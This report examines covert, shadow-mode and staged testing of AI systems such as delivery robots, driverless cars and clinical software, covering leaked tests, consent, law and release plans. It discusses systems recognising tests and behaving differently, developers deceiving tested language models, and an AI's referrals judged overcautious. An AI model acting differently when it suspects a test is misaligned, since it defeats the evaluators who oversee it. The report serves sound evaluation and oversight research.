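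Later checks are consistent with this. In 2023, the Joint Research Centre found no cars that failed the standard laboratory or road tests, but it found some whose emission controls changed in ways that caused heavy pollution, mostly carbon monoxide from petrol cars. Manufacturers said the changes protected the engine under heavy load. The Swedish Transport Agency's *In-Service Conformity Report 2025* (2025) records that 77 of 79 cars already in use passed, and that one of the two failures was an extreme result still under investigation.

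The makers of the delivery robot would face the same problem if they published the conditions for their street tests. If tests took place only in daylight and above freezing, darkness or ice would be a reliable sign that no test was under way.

### Leaks at a nuclear weapons site

People can give a test away before it starts. The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its guards practise against mock attackers, and laser equipment registers the simulated gunshots. The guards know an exercise is taking place, but they are not supposed to know where or how the attack will come.

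On 26 June 2003, the guards faced four attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the US Energy Department's Office of Inspector General, says that the site manager became suspicious and started an inquiry. This led to the discovery that two of the guards taking part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before.

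The two guards denied that the leak had affected what they did, and the simulations could have been too pessimistic. The inspector general concluded only that the results were tainted and unreliable. An executive at Wackenhut, the guards' employer, told The Vindicator, in *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*, that nothing wrong had occurred and that a loss would not have been an issue because people expected one. He was right that the result drew attention only because it was surprising. If the simulations had predicted four wins, the leak would probably have gone unnoticed.

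The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. Most of these practices have an equivalent for a delivery robot.

| What guards described | Equivalent in a robot test |
|---|---|
| Managers revealed the building, the wall and the target in advance | Developers learn the street and the type of dummy |
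| The best-prepared guards replaced those on the schedule | The company sends out its newest and cleanest robot |
| Six or seven extra armed guards waited on standby | Extra remote operators watch the robot |
| Guards placed trucks where they would provide cover | Developers lower the speed limit on the test street |
| Guards put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that registered hits | A technician disables the sensor that records a collision |

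None of the witnesses had documents to support these accounts, and two employees they accused of involvement denied leaking anything. The employees said that training concentrated on the site's weakest points, which were also the natural targets for a test, so a guard might mistake ordinary training for a leak. The same ambiguity could arise if the robot's developers trained it on children running out from behind vans and the testers then staged that scenario. The testers could look for a leak by comparing the robot's results on the chosen street with those on similar streets that nobody had discussed.

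The 2003 leak is especially relevant to robots because it came through computer simulations. A live exercise cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulated most attacks on a computer and repeated some with real people. Anyone who could see the simulations could therefore see the test in advance. A robot company might also rehearse its emergencies in a simulator before staging them on the street. If its developers train the software in the same simulator, the software could practise the exact test without anyone intending to cheat.

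The inspector general also questioned why the guards' employer helped plan exercises its own staff took part in, and recommended stronger barriers between the two roles. A similar problem arose in 2012, when the Energy Department inspected Y-12 after a security breach. *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reports that an official found a copy of the guards' written test in a patrol car the day before they were to take it. The department had to cancel the test and rewrite it.

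The guards' employer had received the test because the federal official responsible for security at the site said he was not qualified to review it. Supervisors at the company told investigators they had not noticed the heading that identified the document as a test key. According to Oak Ridge Today, the inspector general did not find this credible. A robot company's testers could have the same problem if only the developers understood the software well enough to judge whether a test was fair. The testers would need their own expert, or one from outside the company.

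### Patients, chatbots and robots

Subjects can also recognise a test after it begins, even if nobody leaks anything. In the 2004 survey of trainee doctors, 43% of the simulated patients' visits counted as detected. If doctors did 20 percentage points better on the visits they recognised, the average result would overstate their ordinary performance by almost 9 points.

Researchers and campaigners use a similar method on chatbots, opening accounts as fictional teenagers and recording the replies. These tests are cheap and physically safe, but the accounts can look unusual. A tester might ask about drugs within minutes of signing up, when a real teenager might have used the chatbot for homework for months before asking. Testers could measure how much this affects the replies by asking the same question from new accounts and from accounts with a long history of ordinary use.

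Little has been published on covert field tests of robots and driverless cars. Most of the evidence comes from announced trials or crash reports, which don't show how a system responds to an emergency staged without warning. The diesel cases are the closest substitute, but they concern exhaust rather than decisions about people.

Outside testers could at least copy how the West Virginia team got its cars. Crash-test organisations also buy cars from ordinary dealers, so that manufacturers cannot supply specially prepared ones. A tester could order groceries from the delivery robot's makers or book a driverless taxi under an ordinary name.

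That would hide less than it did in 2013, when the two Volkswagens came with their software already installed and the manufacturer had no part in the drives. A company that runs its own fleet can see who made each booking, choose which vehicle to send, assign staff to watch it remotely, and change its software overnight. Testers would therefore need to spread their bookings over many accounts and several months, and find out which version of the software was running each time.

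## Consent, safety and law

A tester who books a delivery robot under an ordinary name deceives only the company that runs it, but one who slides a dummy child into the robot's path on a busy street also deceives onlookers. Shadow-mode testing deceives nobody on the street, but it records people who never agreed to take part. Someone can also get hurt even when the shadow system correctly detects the danger, because its warning is only logged.

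### Recording people who never agreed

A robot's makers can't ask permission from everyone its cameras film. The software already controlling the robot needs those cameras anyway, so testing new software in shadow mode adds little intrusion as long as the images aren't stored. The intrusion grows when an automatic trigger saves a clip and reviewers watch it.

Under EU and UK law, footage of an identifiable person is personal data, even if it was filmed on a public street. The system's makers need a legal basis for using it, but this doesn't have to be consent. They could rely on "legitimate interests", which requires weighing their reasons for filming against the interests of the people they film. They must also tell people about the filming and, if they monitor public places on a large scale, assess the risks first.

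Volkswagen broke these rules with a test car. In 2019, Austrian police stopped the car near Salzburg and noticed its cameras, which were recording surrounding traffic to help develop a driver-assistance system. The car lacked the required signs telling other road users about the filming. In 2022, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million for this and other failings, including the lack of a risk assessment, but did not object to the test drives themselves. A sign on the delivery robot wouldn't spoil a shadow run, because the robot would carry the same sign in ordinary use.

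Blurring faces protects the privacy of people in a clip but hides where a child was looking, which may help reviewers judge whether she was about to step into the road. Manufacturers could blur every clip by default and let a few reviewers see the original for a limited time. Such limits matter because employees can misuse recordings. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had passed around private recordings from customers' cars.

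Hospitals often run silent trials without asking patients for consent. An ethics board let Tonekaboni and colleagues run one this way in their Toronto intensive care unit because the trial would not change anyone's care and the unit lacked the resources to ask every patient, but the trainees who judged the software's estimates had to volunteer. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow run on 13,802 X-rays in Greater Manchester. The hospitals classed the run as a service evaluation, which did not need formal ethics approval.

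A lack of resources may excuse a hospital from asking each patient for consent, but not from posting a notice. According to Harvard Medical School's summary of *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials*, disclosure is a minimum when a trial uses patients' data and may affect clinical decisions. A fully silent trial falls outside that description because it doesn't affect those decisions, but a trial meant to be silent may not always stay silent, as happened in the Saudi sepsis trial.

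### When the silent system is right

*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for ethics boards that more than 20 institutions have adopted or adapted. During the silent stage, the software's output must not influence care or enter patients' records. A protocol could therefore forbid anyone to tell staff that the model predicts a patient will develop sepsis, even if they haven't noticed the risk themselves. If the output does influence care or enter records, the study needs the stricter review that applies to live use.

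The main argument for withholding a system's warnings during a trial is that nobody yet knows whether they are any good. The software for detecting obstructed kidneys in *The silent trial* had scored 0.90 on earlier data, where 1 is perfect, but on new patients it scored 0.50, which is no better than chance. Its score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 after the researchers corrected for differences in the patients' ages and the format of the images, among other things.

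This argument weakens as a model builds a record of accurate predictions. A trial that withholds something from patients usually depends on equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty among experts about whether the withheld treatment or information would help them. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, warn that silent trials make equipoise and informed consent harder to apply, because these trials can withhold predictions that doctors could have acted on.

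Although defenders of withholding the predictions can also argue that patients get the same care they would have had without the trial, the hospital now has information it would otherwise lack, and people generally ought to prevent a death when they can do so with little sacrifice. If nobody opens the file of predictions until the trial ends, no individual ignores a warning, but the hospital still has to justify keeping the file closed.

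In Greater Manchester, withholding the software's results probably did little harm, because the software was meant to move suspicious X-rays up the queue for reporting, not to replace the radiologist. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% of the X-rays, or 138, showed lung cancer, in which case their final settings would have flagged 132 of them, along with 2,855 X-rays without cancer. The researchers anonymised the data before analysing them, which protected patients' privacy but could also have prevented anyone from tracing a patient whose tumour the radiologist had missed. A hospital could avoid this by having an independent person keep the list that links results to patients.

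Whether to speak up also depends on how often the warnings are right. If *p* is the share of warnings that are correct, *B* the benefit of a correct one and *C* the cost of a false one, speaking up helps the people in the trial on average when

- *B* / *C* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

Papareddy and colleagues report that about 27% of alerts from one widely studied sepsis system are correct. For the alerts to do more good than harm, the benefit of a correct one has to be more than 2.7 times the harm of a false one. That is easy to meet, because checking a patient takes a few minutes and untreated sepsis can kill. In the earlier example of braking software, 1.9% of the braking decisions were justified, so the benefit of a correct warning would have to be about 52 times the harm of a false one. That is much harder to meet if a false warning could startle a driver into braking on a fast road.

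Warning staff about patients during a silent trial makes the results less certain, but researchers can limit the uncertainty by deciding in advance when to warn. Suppose a model flags 50 patients as likely to deteriorate, and an independent doctor warns the ward about the ten with the highest scores. Of the other 40, 14 deteriorate. The researchers can't know how many of the ten would have deteriorated without the warning, so the share of correct flags is between 28% (14 of 50) and 48% (24 of 50). Leaving out the ten would give 35% (14 of 40), which is probably too low because those patients had the highest scores.

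Trainees in the Toronto trial judge each patient before they see the software's estimate, so a trainee who already thinks a child is in danger could alert the team without using the software's output. The dilemma of whether to speak up remains when only the software's estimate is alarming.

A shadow system in a vehicle may predict a crash only a second or two ahead, which leaves no time for an independent person to check the prediction. If the system brakes, it is no longer in shadow mode. The dilemma for vehicles therefore arises mostly after the event. Suppose the log shows that the delivery robot's old software keeps missing cyclists at dusk. The makers have no good reason to conceal this, even if fixing the old software spoils the comparison. US carmakers must by law report a safety defect to the federal regulator within five working days of identifying it.

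When a patient comes to harm, clinicians in the UK have legal and professional duties of openness, according to *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*. If an AI system running in shadow mode logged a warning that could have helped, the family could reasonably expect the hospital to tell them.

### Deceiving operators and bystanders

Research ethics allows some deception. US federal rules let an ethics board waive informed consent under several conditions, the main ones being that

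- the research involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of everyday life
- the researchers could not practicably do it with consent
- the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare
- people receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

The American Psychological Association's code also forbids researchers to deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Eto and colleagues require a debriefing whenever a live AI study involves deception. Such rules mostly cover publicly funded or medical research, so a company that tests its own product may fall outside them, but they are still a sensible standard for a covert field test.

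The second condition rules out much of the deception testers might consider, because only the robot always has to be unaware of the test.

| Who | When they must not know | How to reduce the deception |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operators | Only if the test measures their response | Ask them months ahead to agree to tests without notice |
| Bystanders | Only if the test measures their reactions | Put up notices, and have staff nearby to explain |
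| Emergency services | Never | Tell them the time and place beforehand |

Notices about the test could reveal it to a robot that can read. The robot's makers can prevent this by putting the same notices on streets where they aren't testing, so that the robot can't use a notice to tell whether a particular child is a dummy. Some bystanders will miss the notices, so staff should still explain the test to anyone who saw it.

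Unannounced drills can do serious harm. In December 2022, the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children in Michigan, held an active-shooter drill without warning staff or patients. People called emergency services, and armed police arrived prepared for a real attack. The state later agreed to pay $13 million to settle a lawsuit. Testing whether a robot brakes for a dummy is far less frightening than simulating a shooting, but a staged emergency can set off a real and dangerous response.

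ElSherief, Saha and colleagues (2021) compared social media posts from the communities around 114 US schools in the 90 days before and after active-shooter drills. Signs of depression rose by 39%, and signs of stress and anxiety by 42%. The study inferred people's mental states from their posts, and some of the drills were announced, so these figures can't show how much harm the lack of notice caused.

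A staged emergency can also cause a real accident. A passer-by might jump into the road to save the dummy, or a cyclist might swerve to avoid the robot. Suppose each staged emergency has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone. Over the 59 that the makers need, the chance of at least one injury is

- 1 − 0.999^59 ≈ 5.7%

An ethics board that reviews staged emergencies one at a time could approve every one without noticing their combined risk. The makers should estimate the risk of the whole programme and first try to reduce it, for example by using a soft dummy, a quiet street and a spotter who can hold people back. If the risk is still too high, they can stage the emergency on private land with actors who have agreed to take part. This may make it easier for the robot to detect the test, but keeping the test realistic doesn't justify endangering strangers.

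By contrast, an actor who crosses the pavement well ahead of the robot creates little more risk than any other pedestrian. Common events are therefore much easier to justify in a covert test than emergencies, and they are also harder for the robot to recognise as tests.

### The EU's testing rules

The EU's AI Act regulates the testing of high-risk AI systems in real conditions. Article 60 covers tests outside "regulatory sandboxes", which are test schemes supervised by an authority. A company must get its test plan approved and finish within six months, which can be extended once by another six. It must also get informed consent from the test's subjects, who can withdraw at any time. Article 61 lists what subjects must be told before they agree, including the test's aims, conditions and expected length. Article 60 does not require consent for tests of law enforcement systems when asking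 for it would make the test impossible.

Article 60 originally covered only systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, added Article 60a for AI in products such as cars and aircraft. The new testing provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*.

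According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* page, each country decides whether to allow such tests, and one that does must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission before using it. The company and the authority must agree on a test plan. Most of Article 60's conditions still apply, including consent, but not the requirement that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. That condition would have been hard for a vehicle to meet, because nobody can reverse an emergency stop.

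The EU AI Act defines a subject as a person "who participates in testing in real-world conditions", which leaves it unclear whether pedestrians count. If they do, a company would need consent from everyone on the street, and most street tests would be impossible. If they don't, some of the people most at risk have no right to refuse. Remote operators whose responses are part of the test look more clearly like participants. An agreement to unannounced tests over the next six months might meet the consent requirements of Article 61, since it can describe the aims, conditions and length of the test without giving the dates.

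The same amending law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the problems with the original timetable partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The postponement does not cover the testing rules, so companies can test systems against requirements that don't bind them yet. Few of the Act's articles apply directly to cars even after 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. EU vehicle law covers most of the rest.

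A shadow run could fall under these rules even though the software controls nothing. The Act exempts most testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). The definition of such testing depends on where it takes place and what it is for, and doesn't mention control. However, the definition also requires that the system be tested "for its intended purpose", and a company could argue that disconnected software is not. Both readings are plausible, so the robot's makers should ask the authority before they start.

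### Vehicle permits and monitoring

Vehicle law is clearer about shadow mode because it usually depends on who or what is driving. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and releasing a vehicle to the public. These permits cover vehicles that drive themselves on public roads. Tesla therefore had no autonomous test drives to report for 2017, even though its software ran in shadow mode in customers' cars.

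| Rules | What they depend on | Do they cover a shadow run? |
|---|---|---|
| California's permits | The vehicle driving itself on public roads | No |
| US federal crash reports | An automated system being engaged within 30 seconds of the crash | Not because of the shadow software |
| UK road trials | A driver or operator being able to take control | Yes, but the ordinary driver already meets the condition |
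| EU AI Act | The place and purpose of the test | Possibly |
| EU and UK data protection | Recording identifiable people | Yes |
| US medical device rules | What the software is for | Possibly, so the ethics board has to decide |

The last row comes from *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026), which notes that shadow-mode studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review but still need a formal decision about whether the software is a medical device.

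These exemptions apply only while the software's outputs are disconnected from the car's controls. If a faulty update let shadow software steer a car in California, the company could be testing an autonomous vehicle without a permit. The exemptions also leave a gap in the public record, because a crash that the shadow software would have caused but the human driver avoided won't appear in any crash report.

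A covert field test needs the same permits as any other live test of the vehicle. California requires companies to tell local authorities where and when they will test driverless vehicles, but companies can do this without telling their remote operators about a particular staged emergency. Pavement robots often come under city rules instead. San Francisco's 2017 ordinance required a human operator within 30 feet of each robot, which would make it hard to keep a test secret from the operator.

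In the UK, companies can already test self-driving vehicles on public roads if a driver or remote operator is ready to take control. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising vehicles and monitoring them in use, which the government plans to implement fully in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a company responsible for an authorised vehicle can commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator. The company could therefore take a serious legal risk by keeping private a shadow log that revealed a danger in the software that was driving.

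The UN's vehicle rules, which many countries apply, also place duties on manufacturers after approval. The UN's 2021 regulation on automated lane keeping requires them to monitor safety incidents after release. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed draft global rules for automated driving that require a documented safety case and continued monitoring and reporting. Such monitoring can detect accidents that a shadow run or a few dozen staged emergencies would miss, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

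### Honesty toward tested models

If a language model directs a robot, the robot's makers can also lie to the model in words. Anthropic writes in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other aims, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to test for real. The company hopes at least to find ways to help Claude trust it "when it counts". It also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested.

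Habitually lying to a model has a practical drawback, apart from any ethical problem. If a developer tells a model "this is real" in 99 tests for every genuine emergency, a model that learned this ratio would have reason to give the statement only a 1% chance of being true. The developer could then no longer rely on that statement to stop a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones.

Claude Mythos 5 has already made this mistake in the UK AI Security Institute's replays, despite repeated statements that its target or the internet was real. The experiment did not show that earlier deception had taught the model to distrust such statements, so honesty with the model might not have been enough to prevent the mistake.

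Lukas Finnveden proposed in 2025 that developers reserve a special phrase for statements to a model that they guarantee to be true. The phrase would remain credible only if developers never used it falsely, even in a test that would be informative. They would also have to prevent users from imitating it, since anyone who could imitate it could reliably deceive the model.

Developers can avoid many lies by not mentioning the test. In a deployment simulation, for example, the model continues a real conversation, and nobody has to claim that a user is waiting for the reply. The robot's makers could also tell the model in its standing instructions that some situations will be unannounced tests, much as they would ask the remote operators to agree to tests in advance. Because the instructions would be the same every day, the model could not use them to tell whether the child in front of it was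 real.

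## Moving from shadow running to live control

Permits and ethics reviews determine which tests a company may run, but not when the results justify giving new software control. The company needs a plan that states in advance what each test must show before the software gets more control, and what would make the company take that control away.

### A release plan in five stages

Suppose a hospital has 20 robots that carry linen, meals and medicines. Each makes 25 trips a day, travelling about 200 metres and meeting about ten people per trip. With the old software, a robot bumps lightly into someone about once in 5,000 trips, and the developers hope new software will halve that rate. These numbers and the thresholds below are illustrative. A real hospital would choose its thresholds according to how much harm a failure could do.

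| Stage and question | Threshold | What a pass shows, with 95% confidence | Still missing | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: does it have obvious faults? | No contact in 3,000 varied encounters | Contact in fewer than 0.1% of such encounters (3 / 3,000) | Real sensor data and real people | After any contact, fix the fault and restart the count with new scenes |
| Shadow run: does it notice people in these corridors? | No missed person in 6,000 randomly chosen encounters | It misses fewer than 0.05% of people (3 / 6,000) | Braking and people's reactions | After a missed person, return to simulation |
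| Supervised control in three corridors: does it stop in time? | No contact in 1,200 trips | Fewer than 1 contact per 400 trips (3 / 1,200) | Full speed, other wards and trips without an attendant | After a contact, return to shadow mode |
| Wider live use: is it much worse than the old software? | No injury and at most three light contacts in 10,000 trips | Fewer than 1 contact per 1,300 trips (7.75 / 10,000) | Rare events and later changes | After an injury or a fourth contact, return to supervised control |
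| Unannounced checks: does it still give way? | 59 passes in a row | It gives way at least 95% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 5%) | Emergencies too dangerous to stage | After two failures, return to supervised control |

The figure of 7.75 is the highest average number of contacts that would still produce three or fewer 5% of the time.

Passing the supervised stage is weak evidence that the new software rarely bumps into people. Software that bumped into someone once per 1,000 trips, five times as often as the old software, would have a 30% chance of completing the stage's 1,200 trips without a contact. That same software would have only a 1% chance of passing the next stage, while software as good as the developers hope would have about a 2% chance of failing it.

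Even 10,000 trips are too few to show that the new software is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the contact rate, the hospital would need about 235,000 trips with each version, which would take two and a half years if the two versions shared the work equally. The hospital should therefore also count events that happen more often than contacts. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording near misses, unexpected stops and human corrections, because they can reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt.

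For the unannounced checks, an actor could cross well ahead of a robot once each working day. With about 5,000 real encounters a day, the checks would be too rare to make a crossing look like a test. A robot that gives way 99% of the time would still have a 45% chance of failing at least one of 59 checks. The hospital could decide in advance to allow one failure if the robot then passes 34 further checks. This would raise the first robot's chance of passing from 55% to 79%, and the chance for one that gives way only 95% of the time from 5% to 7.5%.

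The hospital should also decide in advance who can send the robots back a stage. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found that monitoring was more useful when linked to corrective steps. The move back can apply to only part of the robots' work. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several had entered active construction zones. According to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*, Waymo then paused its freeway service in every US market and filed two safety recalls.

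### Why the first live hours need fresh evidence

A longer shadow run makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove errors that come from the software not being in control. Suppose five of the robots run the new software in shadow mode for eight weeks, or 7,000 trips, and it commands an emergency stop on 2% of them. The margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, and a run four times as long would halve it. But if people step closer to a robot that the new software is driving, the live rate might be 5%, and a longer shadow run wouldn't reveal this. The first 200 live trips probably would reveal it, because they would include about ten emergency stops instead of four. If the rate were still 2%, there would be a less than 1% chance of ten or more stops in 200 trips.

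The hospital can make mistakes on those first trips less harmful by limiting the robot's speed. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 50 cm to stop from 1 m/s but 12.5 cm from 0.5 m/s, and any collision at the lower speed has a quarter of the energy. However, people may overtake a slow robot or cut in front of it, so results at 0.5 m/s don't show how it will perform at full speed. The hospital should raise the limit in steps and check stopping distances and people's reactions at each step.

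The robots should also start with tasks where staff can easily correct mistakes. They should deliver linen before antibiotics, because a nurse can send back linen that arrives on the wrong ward but nobody can undo a missed dose. They should stay out of lifts at first, because a stuck robot could delay a patient on the way to surgery.

Random assignment makes each trip more informative. A computer picks the old or new software for each trip, so both versions run during the same mix of busy mornings and quiet afternoons. The attendant who walks beside the robot with a stop button doesn't know which version is running. With 1,200 trips for each version, the hospital would have about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in emergency stops from 2% to 4% of trips. The hospital would still need longer periods with each version to measure how people adapt, because someone who learns to push past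 the robot under one version will probably try it under the other.

### Writing down predictions

Before each stage, the developers should write down the rates they expect, with a range, and give a dated copy to someone outside the team. Otherwise they may find an explanation for whatever happens. For the supervised stage, they might predict 24 emergency stops in 1,200 trips with each version. If that rate is correct, chance variation would usually put each count between about 15 and 33. The prediction has to be for the corridors and speed used in the supervised stage, so the shadow run should include some slow trips in those corridors.

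If the hospital records 60 stops with each version, the cause is probably something the versions share, such as people coming over to look at a robot with an attendant. If it records 60 with the new version and 24 with the old, the shadow run failed to predict something specific to the new software.

In both cases, the wrong prediction is evidence about the test method as well as the robot. The developers should recheck the shadow run's other conclusions, including the reassuring ones, before they use it to approve another stage. Far fewer stops than predicted would also be a reason to recheck, since the robot might be failing to notice people. OpenAI's team found faults in the replay used for its deployment simulation by checking the simulation's forecasts against real use.

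### Staged releases in Utah and California

Utah is using similar stages for software that prescribes medicine. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews each prescription after it has been issued. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. The AI can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

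Nolla had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, but its chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the first hundred patients were still critically important. After 100 prescriptions without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and after 500 that upper limit would fall to 0.6%.

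The pilot also offers a chance to check Nolla's internal test results. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, Nolla says its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in those tests. The company must report the live agreement rate to the state. If the true rate is 96%, reviewers would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions. At that rate, nine or more disagreements would occur only about 2% of the time, so that many would cast doubt on the internal tests. High agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because physicians may be inclined to approve a prescription that is already written.

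An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, lacks a numerical prediction. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review 250 patients' renewals before the renewals go out and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. It lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no figure. Doctronic's proposal cited a 99.2% match with clinicians' treatment plans, but that figure came from urgent-care consultations, a different task.

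Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months, or 97% if a second physician's approval also counted. Without a threshold or a definition of agreement, nobody can say whether the system passed. The Utah Department of Commerce set clearer terms for a third company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. The department requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have a 13% chance of passing the first test and would almost certainly fail the second.

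Critics object to how quickly supervision is reduced. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that such designs make human review episodic instead of continuous. If an AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, including one with a dangerous error, a random 10% sample would take ten months on average to include such an error. Reviewers therefore also need other signals, such as patients' complaints and pharmacists' queries.

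California requires a similar progression for driverless cars. Under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before they apply to offer a commercial service. Completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the injury-crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles, while average human drivers in Waymo's comparison have one about every 266,000 miles. The mileage can expose serious faults but can't establish that a car is as safe as a human driver. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

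A robotaxi from Nuro, Lucid and Uber is now part of the way through this process. Nuro, which makes the driving software, began tests with a safety driver in December 2025. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro ran driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas before removing the driver on public roads. Driverless tests on public roads began in November 2026 in four Bay Area cities. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* says that employees will ride next and the public in early 2027. The companies have not published the results required to pass each stage, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the stages were.

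### When an update makes the evidence out of date

The hospital robots' developers will probably change the software during the trial. They can find out how much of the shadow evidence still applies by running the updated version on the saved sensor data. Wherever both versions make the same decision, the update is wrong only if the earlier version was. Therefore, on the saved encounters,

- updated error rate ≤ earlier error rate + share of decisions that changed

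Suppose the earlier version missed fewer than 0.05% of people and the update changes 0.2% of decisions. The updated version could then miss up to 0.25%, five times the earlier limit. But the update changes only 140 decisions across the 70,000 encounters in the shadow run, and two reviewers could check those clips in a few hours. If every changed decision is right, the earlier limit still holds.

This shortcut works only if the update would have received the same inputs. It doesn't work if the developers move a camera, and it can't show where a changed decision would have led the robot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends matching new tests to the change, with targeted tests for minor updates and possibly a full evaluation when the robot's body, powers or core behaviour change. For the hospital, that might mean:

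| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Clearer error messages | Replay, which should show no changed decisions |
| A retrained program for detecting people | Replay, a short shadow run and some supervised trips |
| A higher speed or a heavier load | Braking tests and supervised control |
| Deliveries to the children's ward | A shadow run and supervised control on that ward |

The last change needs new evidence even if the software stays the same, because the people around the robot are different.

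Small adjustments can matter too. Doctronic's AI referred 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians judged 31% of its clinical referrals overcautious. The company says it can tune the system to approve more. If those rates apply to 1,000 requests, about 87 of the 280 referrals would be overcautious. A looser setting would approve some of those, but perhaps also some of the other 193. The 91% agreement rate doesn't cover either group, because the AI had not recommended renewing them. Stanford researcher Michelle Mello warns more generally in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that companies may be able to change a tool significantly after adoption with less scrutiny than it first received.

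### What the plan costs

The hospital's shadow and supervised stages would cost about £20,000 under the illustrative prices below.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second computers | 5 robots × £1,000 | £5,000 |
| Review of random encounters | 6,000 clips × 1 minute × 2 reviewers = 200 hours at £30 | £6,000 |
| Review of disagreements | 700 clips × 5 minutes × 2 reviewers = 117 hours at £30 | £3,500 |
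| Attendants | 2,400 trips × 400 seconds = 267 hours at £20 | £5,300 |

Fitting second computers to all 20 robots would cost another £15,000 but cut the shadow run from eight weeks to two. The hospital could instead record the sensor data and run the new software overnight on one office computer. That would save most of the hardware cost, but the hospital could no longer tell from the log whether the software decides fast enough on the robot.

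Delay can also cause harm. During eight weeks of shadow running and six of supervised control, the old software would make most of the 49,000 trips and bump into about ten people. If the new software is as good as the developers hope, releasing it immediately would prevent about five of those contacts. If it is five times worse than the old software, releasing it immediately would cause about 39 more. On these figures, the trial prevents more contacts than it allows if the chance that the new software is that bad is above 11%.

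That calculation assumes that bad software would stay in use for 14 weeks. If the hospital noticed the problem and switched back within two weeks, the software would cause only about six extra contacts, and the break-even chance would rise to 47%. Good monitoring therefore weakens the case for a long trial. But both calculations treat every contact as equally harmful, and software that bumps into people more often may also hit them harder because it brakes too late. The more likely that is, the more delay the hospital should accept.
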